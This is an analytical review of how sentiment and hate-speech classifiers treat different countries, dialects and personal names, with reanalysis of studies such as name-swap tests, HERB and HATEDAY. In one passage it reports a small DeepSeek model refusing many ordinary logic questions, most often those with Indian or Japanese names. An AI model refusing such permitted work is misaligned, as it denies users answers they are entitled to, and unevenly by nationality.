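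These tweets are hard to classify partly because the classifier has to recognise stance, the writer's attitude to the topic, as well as the topic itself. One person may write about a "horde" at the border to stir up fear and another to mock people who use the word. Sentiment classifiers have the same difficulty. "The minister has finally resigned" can be good or bad news, depending on whether the writer supported the minister. A classifier that has learned to treat resignations as negative will misclassify tweets from a country where most people are celebrating one.

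Some of the offensive tweets that the classifiers missed also count as errors only because the researchers changed their labels. Several students had marked tweets that mentioned the "Wuhan virus" as inoffensive, but the researchers decided that such names were attacks on a group and relabelled the tweets. The classifiers had learned from tweets collected before the pandemic, so they could not have learned this rule.

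Topic can produce different error rates in two countries even if the classifier treats posts on the same topic identically. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of inoffensive posts about everyday life and 25% of inoffensive posts about politics, in both of these invented countries:

| | Country F | Country G |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday posts | 80% | 40% |
| Political posts | 20% | 60% |
| Overall false positive rate | 9% | 17% |

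Harmless posts from G really are flagged almost twice as often as those from the other country, but the difference comes from topic, not dialect. Adding labelled political posts from either country to the training data might therefore help, while adding labelled posts about everyday life in G would do little.

The way researchers collect training data can create such errors. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, describe topic-biased sampling, in which researchers search for subjects that attract abuse. A classifier can then learn to react to the subject instead of the abuse. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Waseem and Hovy's (2016) dataset, one of the five they used. Most of its sexist tweets come from arguments about an Australian television show, and most of its racist ones are anti-Muslim. A classifier trained on it could plausibly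 flag harmless tweets by Australian viewers of the show while missing racism against other groups. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on it labelled no more than 0.3% of tweets in either dialect racist.

Researchers can't always separate topic from dialect. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) sorted a large set of labelled tweets into topics by which words appear together. Two topics were especially common among abusive tweets, and one was strongly linked to African American English. Such a "topic" may consist largely of dialect words, in which case comparing only tweets on the same topic would remove some of the dialect bias that researchers are trying to measure. The same could happen with a topic made up mainly of Nigerian slang.

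### National varieties in newer models

Most of the classifiers in these studies are old, and some only count words. Newer language models were trained on far more text from around the world, but research on them still finds differences between varieties of English. In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on Australian, British and Indian English. They collected Google reviews of places in the three countries and comments from Reddit forums about those countries or their cities, such as the India and Melbourne forums. One person for each country labelled the texts as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not. The researchers trained and tested each model separately on each country's texts. The table gives average macro F1 scores out of 100.

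| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 94 | 86 | 64 |
| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 78 | 78 | 69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 62 | 58 | 56 |

The Indian scores are lowest in every row, even though the models were trained on Indian examples. The Indian texts were shorter, which gives a model less information, and some of the Indian Reddit comments mixed English with other languages. Poor labels don't seem to be the reason. When a second person labelled 50 texts per country, agreement on sentiment was slightly higher for India than for Australia.

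The researchers then read a sample of the texts that Mistral, one of the better models, had misclassified. They counted 97 features of Indian dialect in 90 Indian texts, 9 of Australian dialect in 70 Australian texts and 7 of British dialect in 53 British texts. They suggest that dialect makes classification harder. That is likely, but the count alone doesn't show it, because correctly classified Indian texts would also contain many features of Indian English, and the researchers didn't count the features in those texts.

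Training Mistral on one country's texts made it worse at recognising sarcasm in another's, but had little effect on how well it recognised sentiment. Sarcasm often depends on local knowledge. For example, "Another perfect morning on the Northern line" is clearly a complaint only to people who know the London Underground. Most sentiment classifiers have no separate class for sarcasm, so they may count such a tweet as positive. This could affect countries unequally. In the Reddit data, 42% of the Australian comments were labelled sarcastic, compared with 22% of the British and 13% of the Indian, although the choice of forums and the judgement of a single labeller per country may explain much of that difference.

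The gap between varieties also depends on which texts researchers choose. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (Srirag, Painter and colleagues, 2024) used star ratings as labels and added reviews from New York. With only one-star and five-star reviews, the average F1 was 95.0 for Indian English and 93.5 for American English. With two-star and four-star reviews, which are harder to tell apart, it fell to 75.6 for Indian English but only to 86.5 for American English. A test with only extreme opinions would have suggested that the models handle Indian English slightly better than American English. Many tweets are closer to the harder reviews, because they express mild or mixed feelings.

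Comparisons between real texts from different countries always mix dialect with topic. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, avoided this by changing only the grammar. They used a program to rewrite quiz questions according to the rules of six varieties of English, so that "She is always studying" might become "She always be studying". They then put the original and rewritten questions to three language models. On a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, accuracy fell for all three models:

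| Variety | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | −3.6 points | −2.8 points | −1.9 points |
| Indian English | −3.2 points | −4.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Singaporean English | −4.8 points | −5.6 points | −3.1 points |

The much larger drop that Pan and colleagues emphasise, of up to about 20%, is misleading. It covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so accuracy on them could only fall. On MMLU, a harder test, Gemma 2B got 34.1% of the questions right in both standard and Singaporean English. After the questions were rewritten in Singaporean English, it missed 21.6% of those it had got right in standard English. About as many must have changed from wrong to right, which suggests the model was often guessing.

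Three of the rules each accounted for at least 45% of the drop in accuracy on the questions they applied to: using "it" where standard English has "there" (as in "It's a problem with the car"), leaving out "is" or "are", and replacing "you" with "y'all". The rewritten questions also had higher perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Singaporean English had the largest increase in perplexity and generally the largest loss of accuracy.

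These results come from reviews and quiz questions, not tweets, and they don't show whether the errors would raise or lower a country's average. Researchers could test this for grammar by rewriting labelled tweets in the same way and measuring how the "negative" or "hateful" scores change. The test would miss local words such as "presstitute", because a program that follows grammar rules doesn't add them.

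## What changing only the names in a tweet shows

A name-swap test, like the grammar test by Pan and colleagues, changes only one thing in a text. The researcher replaces a personal name in a tweet with one common in another country and runs the classifier on both versions. "Stuck on a train with Emma for three hours" and "Stuck on a train with Fatima for three hours" have the same author, topic and dialect, so they should get the same sentiment label, and any difference in their scores comes from the classifier.

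This reasoning fails when the name affects the correct label. Replacing "Stalin" with "Oliver" in "He talks just like Stalin", for example, removes the insult. Even when the correct label stays the same, the test shows only that the classifier is inconsistent. Human labels are needed to tell which output is wrong. The test also measures the effect of the names mentioned in a tweet, not the effect of where its author lives.

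### The procedure

Barriere and Cifuentes used 8,891 tweets, a random tenth of the English tweets they had downloaded from the collection by Mozetič and colleagues. They searched the tweets for personal names with a name-recognition program from the software library spaCy, then replaced each name with a random common name of the same gender from a chosen country. Their lists of names came from Wikidata, a public database, and contained about 29,500 first names and 14,800 surnames from 194 countries.

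They made 50 versions of each tweet for each country and ran four Cardiff NLP classifiers on them: the multilingual sentiment model and the English models for emotion, hate speech and offensive language. For each class, they compared the number of predictions with the number for the original tweets:

change = (versions in the class / 50 − original tweets in the class) / original tweets in the class

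If the classifier labelled 100 original tweets and 6,000 of the new versions angry, the 6,000 would correspond to 120 tweets, a change of +20%. The table gives the changes for five of the 15 countries in the main results.

| Names from | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Anger (%) | Optimism (%) | Hateful (%) | Offensive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4 | −4.6 | +2.7 | +0.6 | +23.5 | +4.8 |
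| United States | +5.0 | −4.9 | +4.0 | −0.5 | +22.0 | +6.1 |
| India | +7.9 | −4.4 | +8.7 | −6.1 | +10.0 | −1.6 |
| Hungary | +4.9 | −6.1 | −1.4 | −17.2 | +6.5 | −2.1 |
| Morocco | +4.2 | −5.2 | +60.3 | −33.2 | +2.0 | −4.9 |

The paper's abstract reports that "certain country names" can change hate-speech predictions by up to 23% and anger predictions by up to 60%. The researchers inserted people's names, not words such as "Morocco", and the percentages are relative changes in the number of tweets assigned to a class.

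### How large the changes are

A relative change can be large because the class is small. The paper doesn't give the number of tweets in each class, but its table contains enough information to estimate the shares. Every version that enters the hateful class must leave the non-hateful class. With British names, the hateful class grew by 23.5% and the non-hateful class shrank by 0.2%, so

hateful / non-hateful ≈ 0.2 / 23.5 ≈ 0.009

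The classifier labelled about 0.8% of the original tweets hateful, as estimated from the figures for all the countries. British names raised the share to about 1.0%, while Moroccan names left it at about 0.8%, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points.

The hate-speech result may also depend on very few tweets. All 15 changes in the hateful class are multiples of 0.5%. This would happen if the classifier had labelled only four original tweets hateful, because each tweet has 50 versions per country and one version in 200 is 0.5%. The non-hateful column would then imply that the program had found names in only about 500 of the 8,891 tweets. These numbers are inferences, but the pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If they are right, British names added 47 hateful versions and Moroccan names added 4. The 50 versions of a single borderline tweet could account for nearly all of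 that difference.

The result for anger is much stronger. The changes in the four emotion classes must also add up to zero, and the original shares that fit best are about 60% joy, 18% anger, 12% sadness and 10% optimism. Moroccan names therefore raised the share of tweets classified as angry from about 18% to about 29%, while British names raised it by only half a percentage point. The emotion classifier has no neutral class, so many of the tweets that changed class may express little emotion in either version.

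Turkish names raised anger predictions by only 4.8%, although most people in both Turkey and Morocco are Muslim. A general association between Muslim names and anger would therefore not fully explain the Moroccan result. That result could come from Arabic names in particular, or from something unusual in the Moroccan name list. Results for names from Algeria, Egypt and Jordan would help to separate these explanations, but the published table doesn't include them.

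### The original tweets are not a neutral baseline

Replacement names from each of the 15 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, made the sentiment predictions more negative than they were for the original tweets. Barriere and Cifuentes suggest that the replacement names don't fit the tweets as naturally as the originals. Many of the original names probably also belonged to celebrities. A fan's tweet about Taylor Swift loses some of its meaning when her name is replaced with an ordinary one like Margaret Hughes, whichever country the new name comes from.

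An increase of 5.4% in negative predictions therefore doesn't show a bias against British names. Comparing countries is more useful, since each country's names replace the same originals, but the ranking depends on the measure. Barriere and Cifuentes also report that the average difference between the positive and negative scores fell by 0.014 with British names, 0.020 with Moroccan names and 0.027 with Indian names. By this measure, Moroccan names fare worse than British ones, but they produced fewer negative predictions.

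It is also unclear whom the hate-speech difference harms. If the affected tweets are real attacks, the classifier misses more of them when the target has a Moroccan name. If they are harmless, it wrongly flags more of them when they mention someone with a British name. Barriere and Cifuentes describe the British result as favouring hate-speech detection "even as a false positive", but they used no labels showing which tweets were hateful, so they couldn't count false positives.

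Hate speech is also the class for which the correct label is most likely to depend on the name. "Send him back where he came from" is more clearly hateful when "him" is someone with a foreign name. If the classifier were picking up on this, it would label more tweets hateful with Moroccan names than with British ones, but it labeled fewer.

### Unfamiliar names and perplexity

Barriere and Cifuentes suspect pretraining causes the differences. A language model trained on many sentences about people called Emma and few about people called Soufiane may represent the two names differently, and a classifier built on that model may score tweets that contain them differently.

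They measured familiarity with perplexity, using a method from *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019). The method hides one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden token, based on the rest of the text. For a text with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on,

log-perplexity = −[ln P(w₁ | the other tokens) + ln P(w₂ | the other tokens) + …]

If the three tokens in a text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the text's log-perplexity is 4.6. If a less familiar name lowers the last probability from 0.1 to 0.001, the log-perplexity rises to 9.2. In practice, the new name would also change the probabilities of the other tokens.

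The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would make higher values mean more familiar text and reverse the meaning of every correlation. The sign is probably a mistake, because Barriere and Cifuentes's interpretation of their results fits the standard definition, which *Transparency at the Source* (2023) gives.

They calculated two kinds of correlation between log-perplexity and the classifiers' scores. A global correlation compares all the tweets with each other. A local correlation compares only versions of the same tweet. These invented figures show how the two can have opposite signs:

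| Tweet | Name | Log-perplexity | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short complaint | familiar | 20 | 0.80 |
| Short complaint | unfamiliar | 24 | 0.82 |
| Long news item | familiar | 60 | 0.10 |
| Long news item | unfamiliar | 64 | 0.12 |

Across the four rows, higher perplexity mostly goes with lower negative scores, because the news item is longer and more neutral than the complaint. But within each tweet, the less familiar name raises the negative score. Only the local correlation, which compares versions of the same tweet, can show an effect of the name.

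### Correlations across all tweets

Barriere and Cifuentes calculated the global correlations using the English tweets and Google translations of them into other languages. They chose Basque and Maori as languages that would be unfamiliar to the models. The table converts their figures to the usual scale from −1 to 1.

| Score | English | Basque | Maori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −0.11 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
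| Neutral | 0.19 | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| Positive | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Hateful | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

In English, less familiar tweets tend to get higher neutral scores, and Dutch, Spanish, Hindi, Malayalam and Turkish follow the same pattern for sentiment. In Basque and Maori, less familiar tweets tend to get higher negative and hateful scores. This suggests that the classifiers handle unfamiliar text differently depending on whether the language itself is familiar to them.

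Barriere and Cifuentes conclude that the less a text in an unknown language resembles the training data, the more negative the prediction will be. This fits the negative scores, but the positive scores hardly change, and in Maori they rise slightly. The main shift is from neutral to negative.

These correlations are also weak evidence about the effect of names. Log-perplexity is a sum over tokens, so longer tweets usually have higher values, and length can be related to sentiment for other reasons. *Transparency at the Source* divides the sum by the number of tokens, which reduces this problem. Machine translation adds another problem, since it may produce worse Maori for slang and insults than for news. Nobody checked whether the original labels still fit the translated tweets.

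### Correlations within one tweet

The local correlations avoid most of these problems because only the name changes. Across all countries, perplexity correlated at 0.11 with the negative score and −0.14 with the positive score, so the same tweet tended to score as slightly more negative when the name was less familiar.

The correlation of −0.14 is weak, so perplexity accounts for about 2% of the variation in positive scores between versions of a tweet. The correlation was stronger for British names (−0.18) than for Indian (−0.12), Hungarian (−0.11) or Moroccan names (−0.08).

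These figures each compare names from a single country, so they help explain why one British name gets a higher positive score than another, but not why British names as a group differ from Indian ones. They also don't explain the largest result, since perplexity and the anger score correlated at only 0.02 among Moroccan names. That correlation provides no evidence that Moroccan names raise the anger score because they are all unfamiliar, though that remains possible. In a poster about the study, Barriere and Cifuentes say that perplexity "does not fully explain negative bias".

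Even a strong correlation would not prove that rarity causes the change. Barriere and Cifuentes didn't count how often each name appeared in the pretraining text, and perplexity also depends on the rest of the tweet and on how the model divides the name into tokens. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) showed that the scoring method overestimates the likelihood of words outside the model's vocabulary. The model splits such a word into several pieces, and when one piece is hidden, it can often predict that piece from the others, so a rare name can look more familiar than it is.

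Rarity also correlates with ethnicity. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) found that US first names given mostly to women and to people who aren't white were rarer in the training text of four language models. A lower score for such names could come from their rarity, from how people with those names are described in the training text, or both.

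An and Rudinger (2023) separated some of these factors in *Nichelle and Nancy*. They put 686 American first names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and recorded which wrong answers the language model BERT chose for each name. They then tried to tell two groups of names apart from those errors alone. For most pairs of groups, they were right almost every time, compared with the roughly half expected if the model treated names alike.

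This was true for Black and white women's names that BERT keeps as single tokens, so token count can't explain that difference. It was also true for names from the same demographic group with different numbers of tokens, so token count and demographic group both matter. An and Rudinger did not hold frequency constant, but *Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models* (2023) reports that frequency directly affects predictions in a similar task.

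Adding more text that contains Moroccan names might not be enough to make a classifier treat them like British names. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested how well models find names and other cultural terms in Arabic and English texts. The models generally did best on terms of medium frequency and had trouble with both very rare and very common ones. One explanation it examines is that many Arabic words have several meanings.

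### Names that match the language of the tweet

In an earlier study, *Are Text Classifiers Xenophobic?*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) ran the multilingual sentiment classifier on tweets in ten languages, including English, Arabic, Polish and Turkish. The classifier tended to give more positive scores when the names came from a country where people speak the tweet's language. Turkish names, for example, should get relatively more positive scores in Turkish tweets than in English ones.

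The effect of a country's names therefore depends on the language of the tweet. Most tweets from Turkey are in Turkish, so an analyst can't infer from the results for English tweets how the classifier treats Turkish names in them. The effect matters more for people who are often mentioned in a foreign language, such as immigrants, and for analysts who study a country only through its English tweets. The published chart adjusts the scores separately for each language, so it shows which names score best within a language but not whether the effect is larger in Polish than in Arabic.

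The same study used English comments from a European online platform for citizen participation to test a classifier that predicts whether a comment supports or opposes a proposal. With British men's names, the number of comments labelled "in favour" fell by 3%, compared with 12% for Turkish and Italian men's names. But the number labelled "against" rose by 13% with the British names and by 5% with the Turkish ones. As with the tweets, which names the classifier treats worse depends on the label.

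### Stating the country directly

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *HERB*, added a place to the text instead of changing a name. They put "I am from" and the name of the place at the start of 478 texts from a white supremacist forum, then measured how the scores from a publicly available hate-speech classifier changed. The last column is calculated from their counts and average changes.

| Country added | Texts with a higher hateful score | Texts with a lower hateful score | Average change |
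|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 48 | 430 | −0.034 |
| Mexico | 228 | 250 | −0.003 |
| Syria | 299 | 179 | +0.007 |
| Uganda | 327 | 151 | +0.020 |

The average hateful score was about 0.05 higher when the added sentence named Uganda than when it named Ireland. Accuracy fell from 88.1% on the original texts to 84.3% with the added sentence, across all the countries. Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with a sentence that names no place, so some of that fall may come from adding any sentence.

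This test is closer to the question of where authors live, because the added sentence gives the writer's origin. Its results differed from those of the name swaps, where British names raised "hateful" predictions more than Moroccan ones did. The studies used different classifiers and texts, so the results don't contradict each other.

However, the added sentence can change what a text means. An insult about Africans reads differently after "I am from Uganda", because it could be irony or self-criticism. The sentence often isn't neutral on a forum where people argue about race and immigration, although Li and colleagues treat it as neutral. Few people begin a post by stating their country, so the effect may also be a different size in ordinary tweets.

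The effect also depends on the kind of text. When Li and colleagues added "The cast is from" and a country to film reviews, a sentiment classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 92.7%. The reviews are usually much longer than forum posts, and where the actors come from has little to do with whether someone enjoyed the film.

### A link to what the pretraining text says

The evidence from perplexity concerns how familiar a name is, while *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (2023) looked at what the pretraining text says about different nationalities. Its method, LABDet, has two steps. The researchers first trained a simple sentiment classifier on the output of a pretrained language model, without changing the model itself. The training sentences, such as "This experience is making me feel happy", mentioned no nationality, so the classifier could not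 learn a nationality bias from them.

They then scored sentences such as "This Syrian person is neutral" and subtracted the score of the same sentence with the nationality hidden. The sentence with the hidden nationality is a clearer baseline than the original tweets in the name-swap study. A negative difference means the nationality word lowers the score.

They compared these results for the English model BERT with its pretraining text, mostly English Wikipedia. They collected sentences mentioning each of 30 nationalities and other groups, hid the group's name and used another sentiment classifier to measure how positive the rest of each sentence was.

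| Group | Sentences in the pretraining text | Average positivity of those sentences | Effect of the word on BERT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 43,000 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Turk | 7,000 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| German | 593,000 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| Moroccan | 13,000 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| Nigerian | 25,000 | 0.68 | +0.24 |
| Brazilian | 76,000 | 0.72 | +0.40 |
| American | 1,554,000 | 0.72 | +0.08 |

Across all 30 groups, the last two columns correlated at 0.59. Groups that appear in more positive sentences tend to get higher scores, and differences in positivity account for about a third of the variation. How often a group is mentioned seems to make little difference. The 15 groups mentioned most often have an average effect of −0.03, and the other 15 have an average of +0.01. "German" is among the most common words in the list but lowers the score, possibly because so many of the sentences containing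 it are about the world wars.

The researchers say the correlation strongly suggests that the pretraining text causes the bias. This is plausible, and the correlation is more direct evidence than perplexity because they examined the text itself. But they didn't retrain BERT on altered text, which would be the clearest test. The results also concern nationality words in a model that nobody had fine-tuned on tweets. They don't explain why Moroccan names raise anger predictions, especially since "Moroccan" had almost no effect on BERT's sentiment score.

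LABDet also found different patterns in different languages, which fits the finding that names get better scores in their own language. For example, the word for a Turkish person raised the score by 0.16 in a Turkish model and lowered it by 0.40 in a Dutch one. The word for a Greek person lowered the score by 0.17 in the Turkish model and raised it by 0.40 in the Dutch one.

### How wording affects the result

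Many bias tests use templates, which are sentences that researchers write with a gap for a name or group. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested whether small changes in wording affect the results. They took seven templates for measuring gender bias in sentiment classifiers and wrote 40 variations with nearly the same meaning. For example, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation".

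The conclusion changed for 13 of the 40 variations. In nine cases a significant bias towards men disappeared, in one it became a bias towards women, and in three a bias towards men appeared where the original had shown none. In a similar test of a toxicity classifier, rewording cut by 25% a measure of how much false positive rates differed between groups, but more than doubled the equivalent measure for false negative rates.

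This is a problem for *HERB*, which used one added sentence per task, and less so for Ghosh and colleagues, who placed words from seven countries in 33 sentences. LABDet's results were more stable. In most languages, its scores from written templates correlated closely with its scores from real sentences (0.89 on average), though Arabic was an exception.

Barriere and Cifuentes used real tweets, which have more varied wording, to avoid relying on a few templates. But the results still depend on which tweets contain a name that the program recognises. If only four original tweets were in the hateful class, the hate-speech result could change as easily as one based on a few templates.

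### Recognition errors and unnatural combinations

Barriere and Cifuentes checked 100 of the names the program found and judged 88% to be correct. In the other cases, they may have replaced something else, such as a brand or a place. Changing "I love Paris in spring" to "I love Mehmet in spring", for example, tests how the classifier handles an odd sentence as well as a Turkish name. These mistakes affect the same tweets for every country, so they probably distort comparisons between countries less than comparisons with the original tweets.

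The names that the program missed may matter more. VentureBeat's *Researchers claim bias in AI named entity recognition models* describes research that tested several such programs, including spaCy, for unequal treatment of different groups' names. If the program finds "Emma" more reliably than "Soufiane", tweets about people with familiar English names will make up too much of the sample. The test would then measure how the classifier's score changes when a Moroccan name replaces an English one in, for example, a tweet about an American singer. The same name might affect the score differently in a tweet about Moroccan politics.

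Swapping names can produce unlikely sentences even when the original names are recognised correctly. A tweet might congratulate Giovanni Ricci on winning a US Senate seat or credit *Hamlet* to someone with an Indian name. Barriere and Cifuentes suggest choosing names that fit the data better or using a generative model to make the changes. More natural replacements would make the test more realistic, but they could also involve changing other words, which would weaken the argument that only the name matters.

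### What a name stands for

A name doesn't identify a country. Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, note that "Mohammed" is now one of the most common names for UK newborns, although people traditionally associate it with the Middle East. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, point out that South Indian names often indicate caste and that many Chinese people use Western names at work. "Andrea" is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany, so swapping names between countries can also change the apparent gender.

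The name-swap results suggest that a name's language matters more than its country. Names from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and South Africa raised hateful predictions by similar amounts, from 21.0% to 23.5%. South Africa's list probably contains many English names, and a list of only Zulu and Xhosa names might have given a different result. It is therefore safer to attribute the effect to English names than to British or South African ones.

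Gautam and colleagues distinguish between using names to infer who people are and using names to study how others perceive those people. Names are better suited to the second purpose. A name-swap test measures how the classifier responds to a name, so it doesn't require every Fatima to be Moroccan. But the same name can also suggest a religion, an ethnic group or a social class, which makes the response hard to interpret as bias against a country.

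### Newer models

Large language models also respond to names. Pelosio and colleagues gave several of them questions based on stereotypes, such as whose home is hard to sell because it smells. The questions gave too little information to answer, so the correct answer was "unknown". When they replaced nationalities with typical first names, error rates fell to 68% of their earlier level for GPT-4o and 76% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Most of the errors therefore remained, though some of these may not come from stereotypes, since a model can also guess for other reasons.

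*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) used a better baseline. It tested 29 models on logic questions with either names from seven nationalities or the letters X and Y. For 23 of them, accuracy with each nationality's names was within 4.7 percentage points of accuracy with the letters. The clearest exception was a small DeepSeek model, which scored 13 to 34 points lower with names, mainly because it often refused to answer, including 46% of the questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. Logic questions are very different from tweets, but researchers could create a similar baseline for sentiment by replacing names with a neutral placeholder.

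### From names to a country's average

Names affect a country's average only through tweets that mention people. Suppose 10% of English tweets from Morocco mention someone with a Moroccan name, and 10% of tweets from the UK mention someone with a British name. The estimated share classified as angry is about 29% for the tweets with Moroccan names and 18% for those with British names. If the other tweets are classified as angry equally often in both countries, the names create a gap of about one percentage point between the countries. The same calculation for hate speech gives a gap of less than 0.02 percentage points.

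The effect would be much larger in a study of tweets about politicians, where almost every tweet contains a name. The gap in angry predictions could then approach ten points even if people in both countries wrote about their politicians in the same way. However, well-known politicians' names may have associations of their own, which a test with random common names can't measure.

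## Testing classifiers against human labels from each country

To measure how often a classifier is wrong for each country, researchers need human-labelled tweets from that country. Name-swap tests don't show this error rate.

The most direct method is to draw tweets at random from each country, have people label them and run the classifier on the same tweets. This gives estimates, for each country, of the true share of tweets in a category, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. An analyst can use these to work out how much of a gap between countries comes from what people wrote and how much from classifier errors.

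The tweets should be sampled at random because the false positive rate depends on what the harmless tweets are like. A keyword search for insults returns harmless tweets that are unusually hard to classify, such as ones where friends swear at each other or someone quotes an insult to complain about it. Most harmless tweets in a random sample are more like "Anyone up for football tonight?", which hardly any classifier would flag. The false positive rates that Lwowski and colleagues measured in American cities are probably far higher than the rates for everyday tweets.

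### An early comparison by authors' country

Earlier researchers reused datasets that others had already labelled. For *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) combined seven hate-speech datasets in five languages and used Twitter profiles to find out where the authors were. They compared only two groups per language, the main country and everywhere else. The main country was the United States for English, Spain for Spanish and Brazil for Portuguese. Their measure for false positives was

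difference = |FPR of group 1 − overall FPR| + |FPR of group 2 − overall FPR|

With two groups, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, so this sum equals the gap between them. They calculated the same measure for missed hate speech. The table also gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful tweet above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Language | Classifier | Gap in missed hate (points) | Gap in false positive rate (points) | AUC |
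|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | word-based | 2.6 | 5.3 | 0.92 |
| English | recurrent neural network | 2.4 | 6.1 | 0.94 |
| English | BERT | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Spanish | word-based | 15.2 | 15.4 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | recurrent neural network | 7.1 | 11.3 | 0.72 |
| Spanish | BERT | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| Portuguese | word-based | 9.3 | 2.6 | 0.65 |
| Portuguese | recurrent neural network | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
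| Portuguese | BERT | 7.3 | 7.1 | 0.52 |

BERT seems to be the fairest classifier in English and Spanish, but only because it learned so little. A classifier that guesses has about the same error rates in every country, so a small gap between countries is a good sign only if the classifier is also accurate.

Huang and colleagues conclude that country bias was largest for Spanish and Portuguese. The Spanish evidence is reasonably strong, but the Portuguese test set had only about 280 tweets, fewer than 60 of them hateful, so a 9-point gap in the share of hateful tweets missed could easily be chance. The bias measure also omits the direction of the gap, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers flagged more harmless tweets from Spain or from Latin America.

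More than a third of the English tweets were hateful because researchers had searched for hate speech. The source datasets also came from projects with different search terms and labelling rules. If Americans wrote most of the tweets in one dataset and few of those in another, some of the gap between American and other authors would come from these differences.

### A random day of tweets

*HATEDAY* avoids the problem of search terms. Tonneau and colleagues started with the complete day of tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues had collected, beginning on 21 September 2022, and removed the retweets. They then drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 from each of four countries where people tweet mostly in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States.

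Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. The labellers for India, Kenya and Nigeria were all citizens of the country whose tweets they labelled. Two of the three for the United States were American, and the third was a German who had lived in the US for more than five years. Before starting, each team practised on sets of 100 posts until its agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) reached 0.7.

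All three labellers agreed on 93.4% of tweets in the main task. Most tweets are obviously harmless and easy to agree on, which inflates this figure.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested Perspective API, two small LLMs and the most downloaded open-source hate-speech classifiers for each language or country. Their main measure was average precision. Precision is the fraction of flagged tweets that are hateful. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each hateful tweet when the tweets are sorted from highest score to lowest. If two of ten tweets are hateful and rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first tweet and 2/4 at the fourth, so the average precision is 75%.

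| Country | Hateful tweets (%) | Best average precision (%) | 95% interval | Perspective's average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7 | 42.9 | 37.1–48.7 | 42.9 |
| Nigeria | 0.3 | 30.9 | 29.6–32.2 | 8.6 |
| United States | 0.5 | 12.3 | 8.9–15.7 | 12.3 |
| Kenya | 0.2 | 9.1 | 3.0–15.2 | 9.1 |

Perspective was the best classifier everywhere except Nigeria, where a model trained on Nigerian tweets did much better. That model's interval looks too narrow for a sample with only about 60 hateful tweets, since Perspective's interval on the same tweets is five times as wide.

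The language models did worse than Perspective in all four countries, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The researchers asked each model about each tweet three times and used the fraction of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. This allowed only four possible scores, so thousands of tweets tied in the ranking.

### Average precision depends on the true share

India has the highest average precision in the table and Kenya the lowest, but average precision also depends on how common hate speech is. In a large sample, sorting tweets at random gives an average precision close to the true share of hate speech. The best classifier's average precision is about 25 times that level in India and the United States, which puts them joint last, compared with 45 times in Kenya and 100 times in Nigeria.

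This second ranking is no fairer than the first. At any threshold,

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where p is the true share. The next table applies this to an invented classifier that treats all four countries identically, with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.5% in each.

| Country | True share (%) | Precision (%) | Precision divided by true share |
|---|---|---|---|
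| India | 1.7 | 63 | 37 |
| United States | 0.5 | 33 | 67 |
| Nigeria | 0.3 | 23 | 77 |
| Kenya | 0.2 | 17 | 83 |

Precision makes the classifier look best in India and the ratio makes it look best in Kenya, even though the classifier is not biased. The ratio also has a different maximum in each country. A perfect classifier would be 59 times as precise as chance in India and 500 times as precise in Kenya.

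The first ranking is also weak because it compares different classifiers, whereas an analyst comparing countries would normally use one classifier for all of them. Perspective does 25 times better than chance in India and the United States, 29 times better in Nigeria and 45 times better in Kenya, so most of Nigeria's apparent advantage comes from having its own model.

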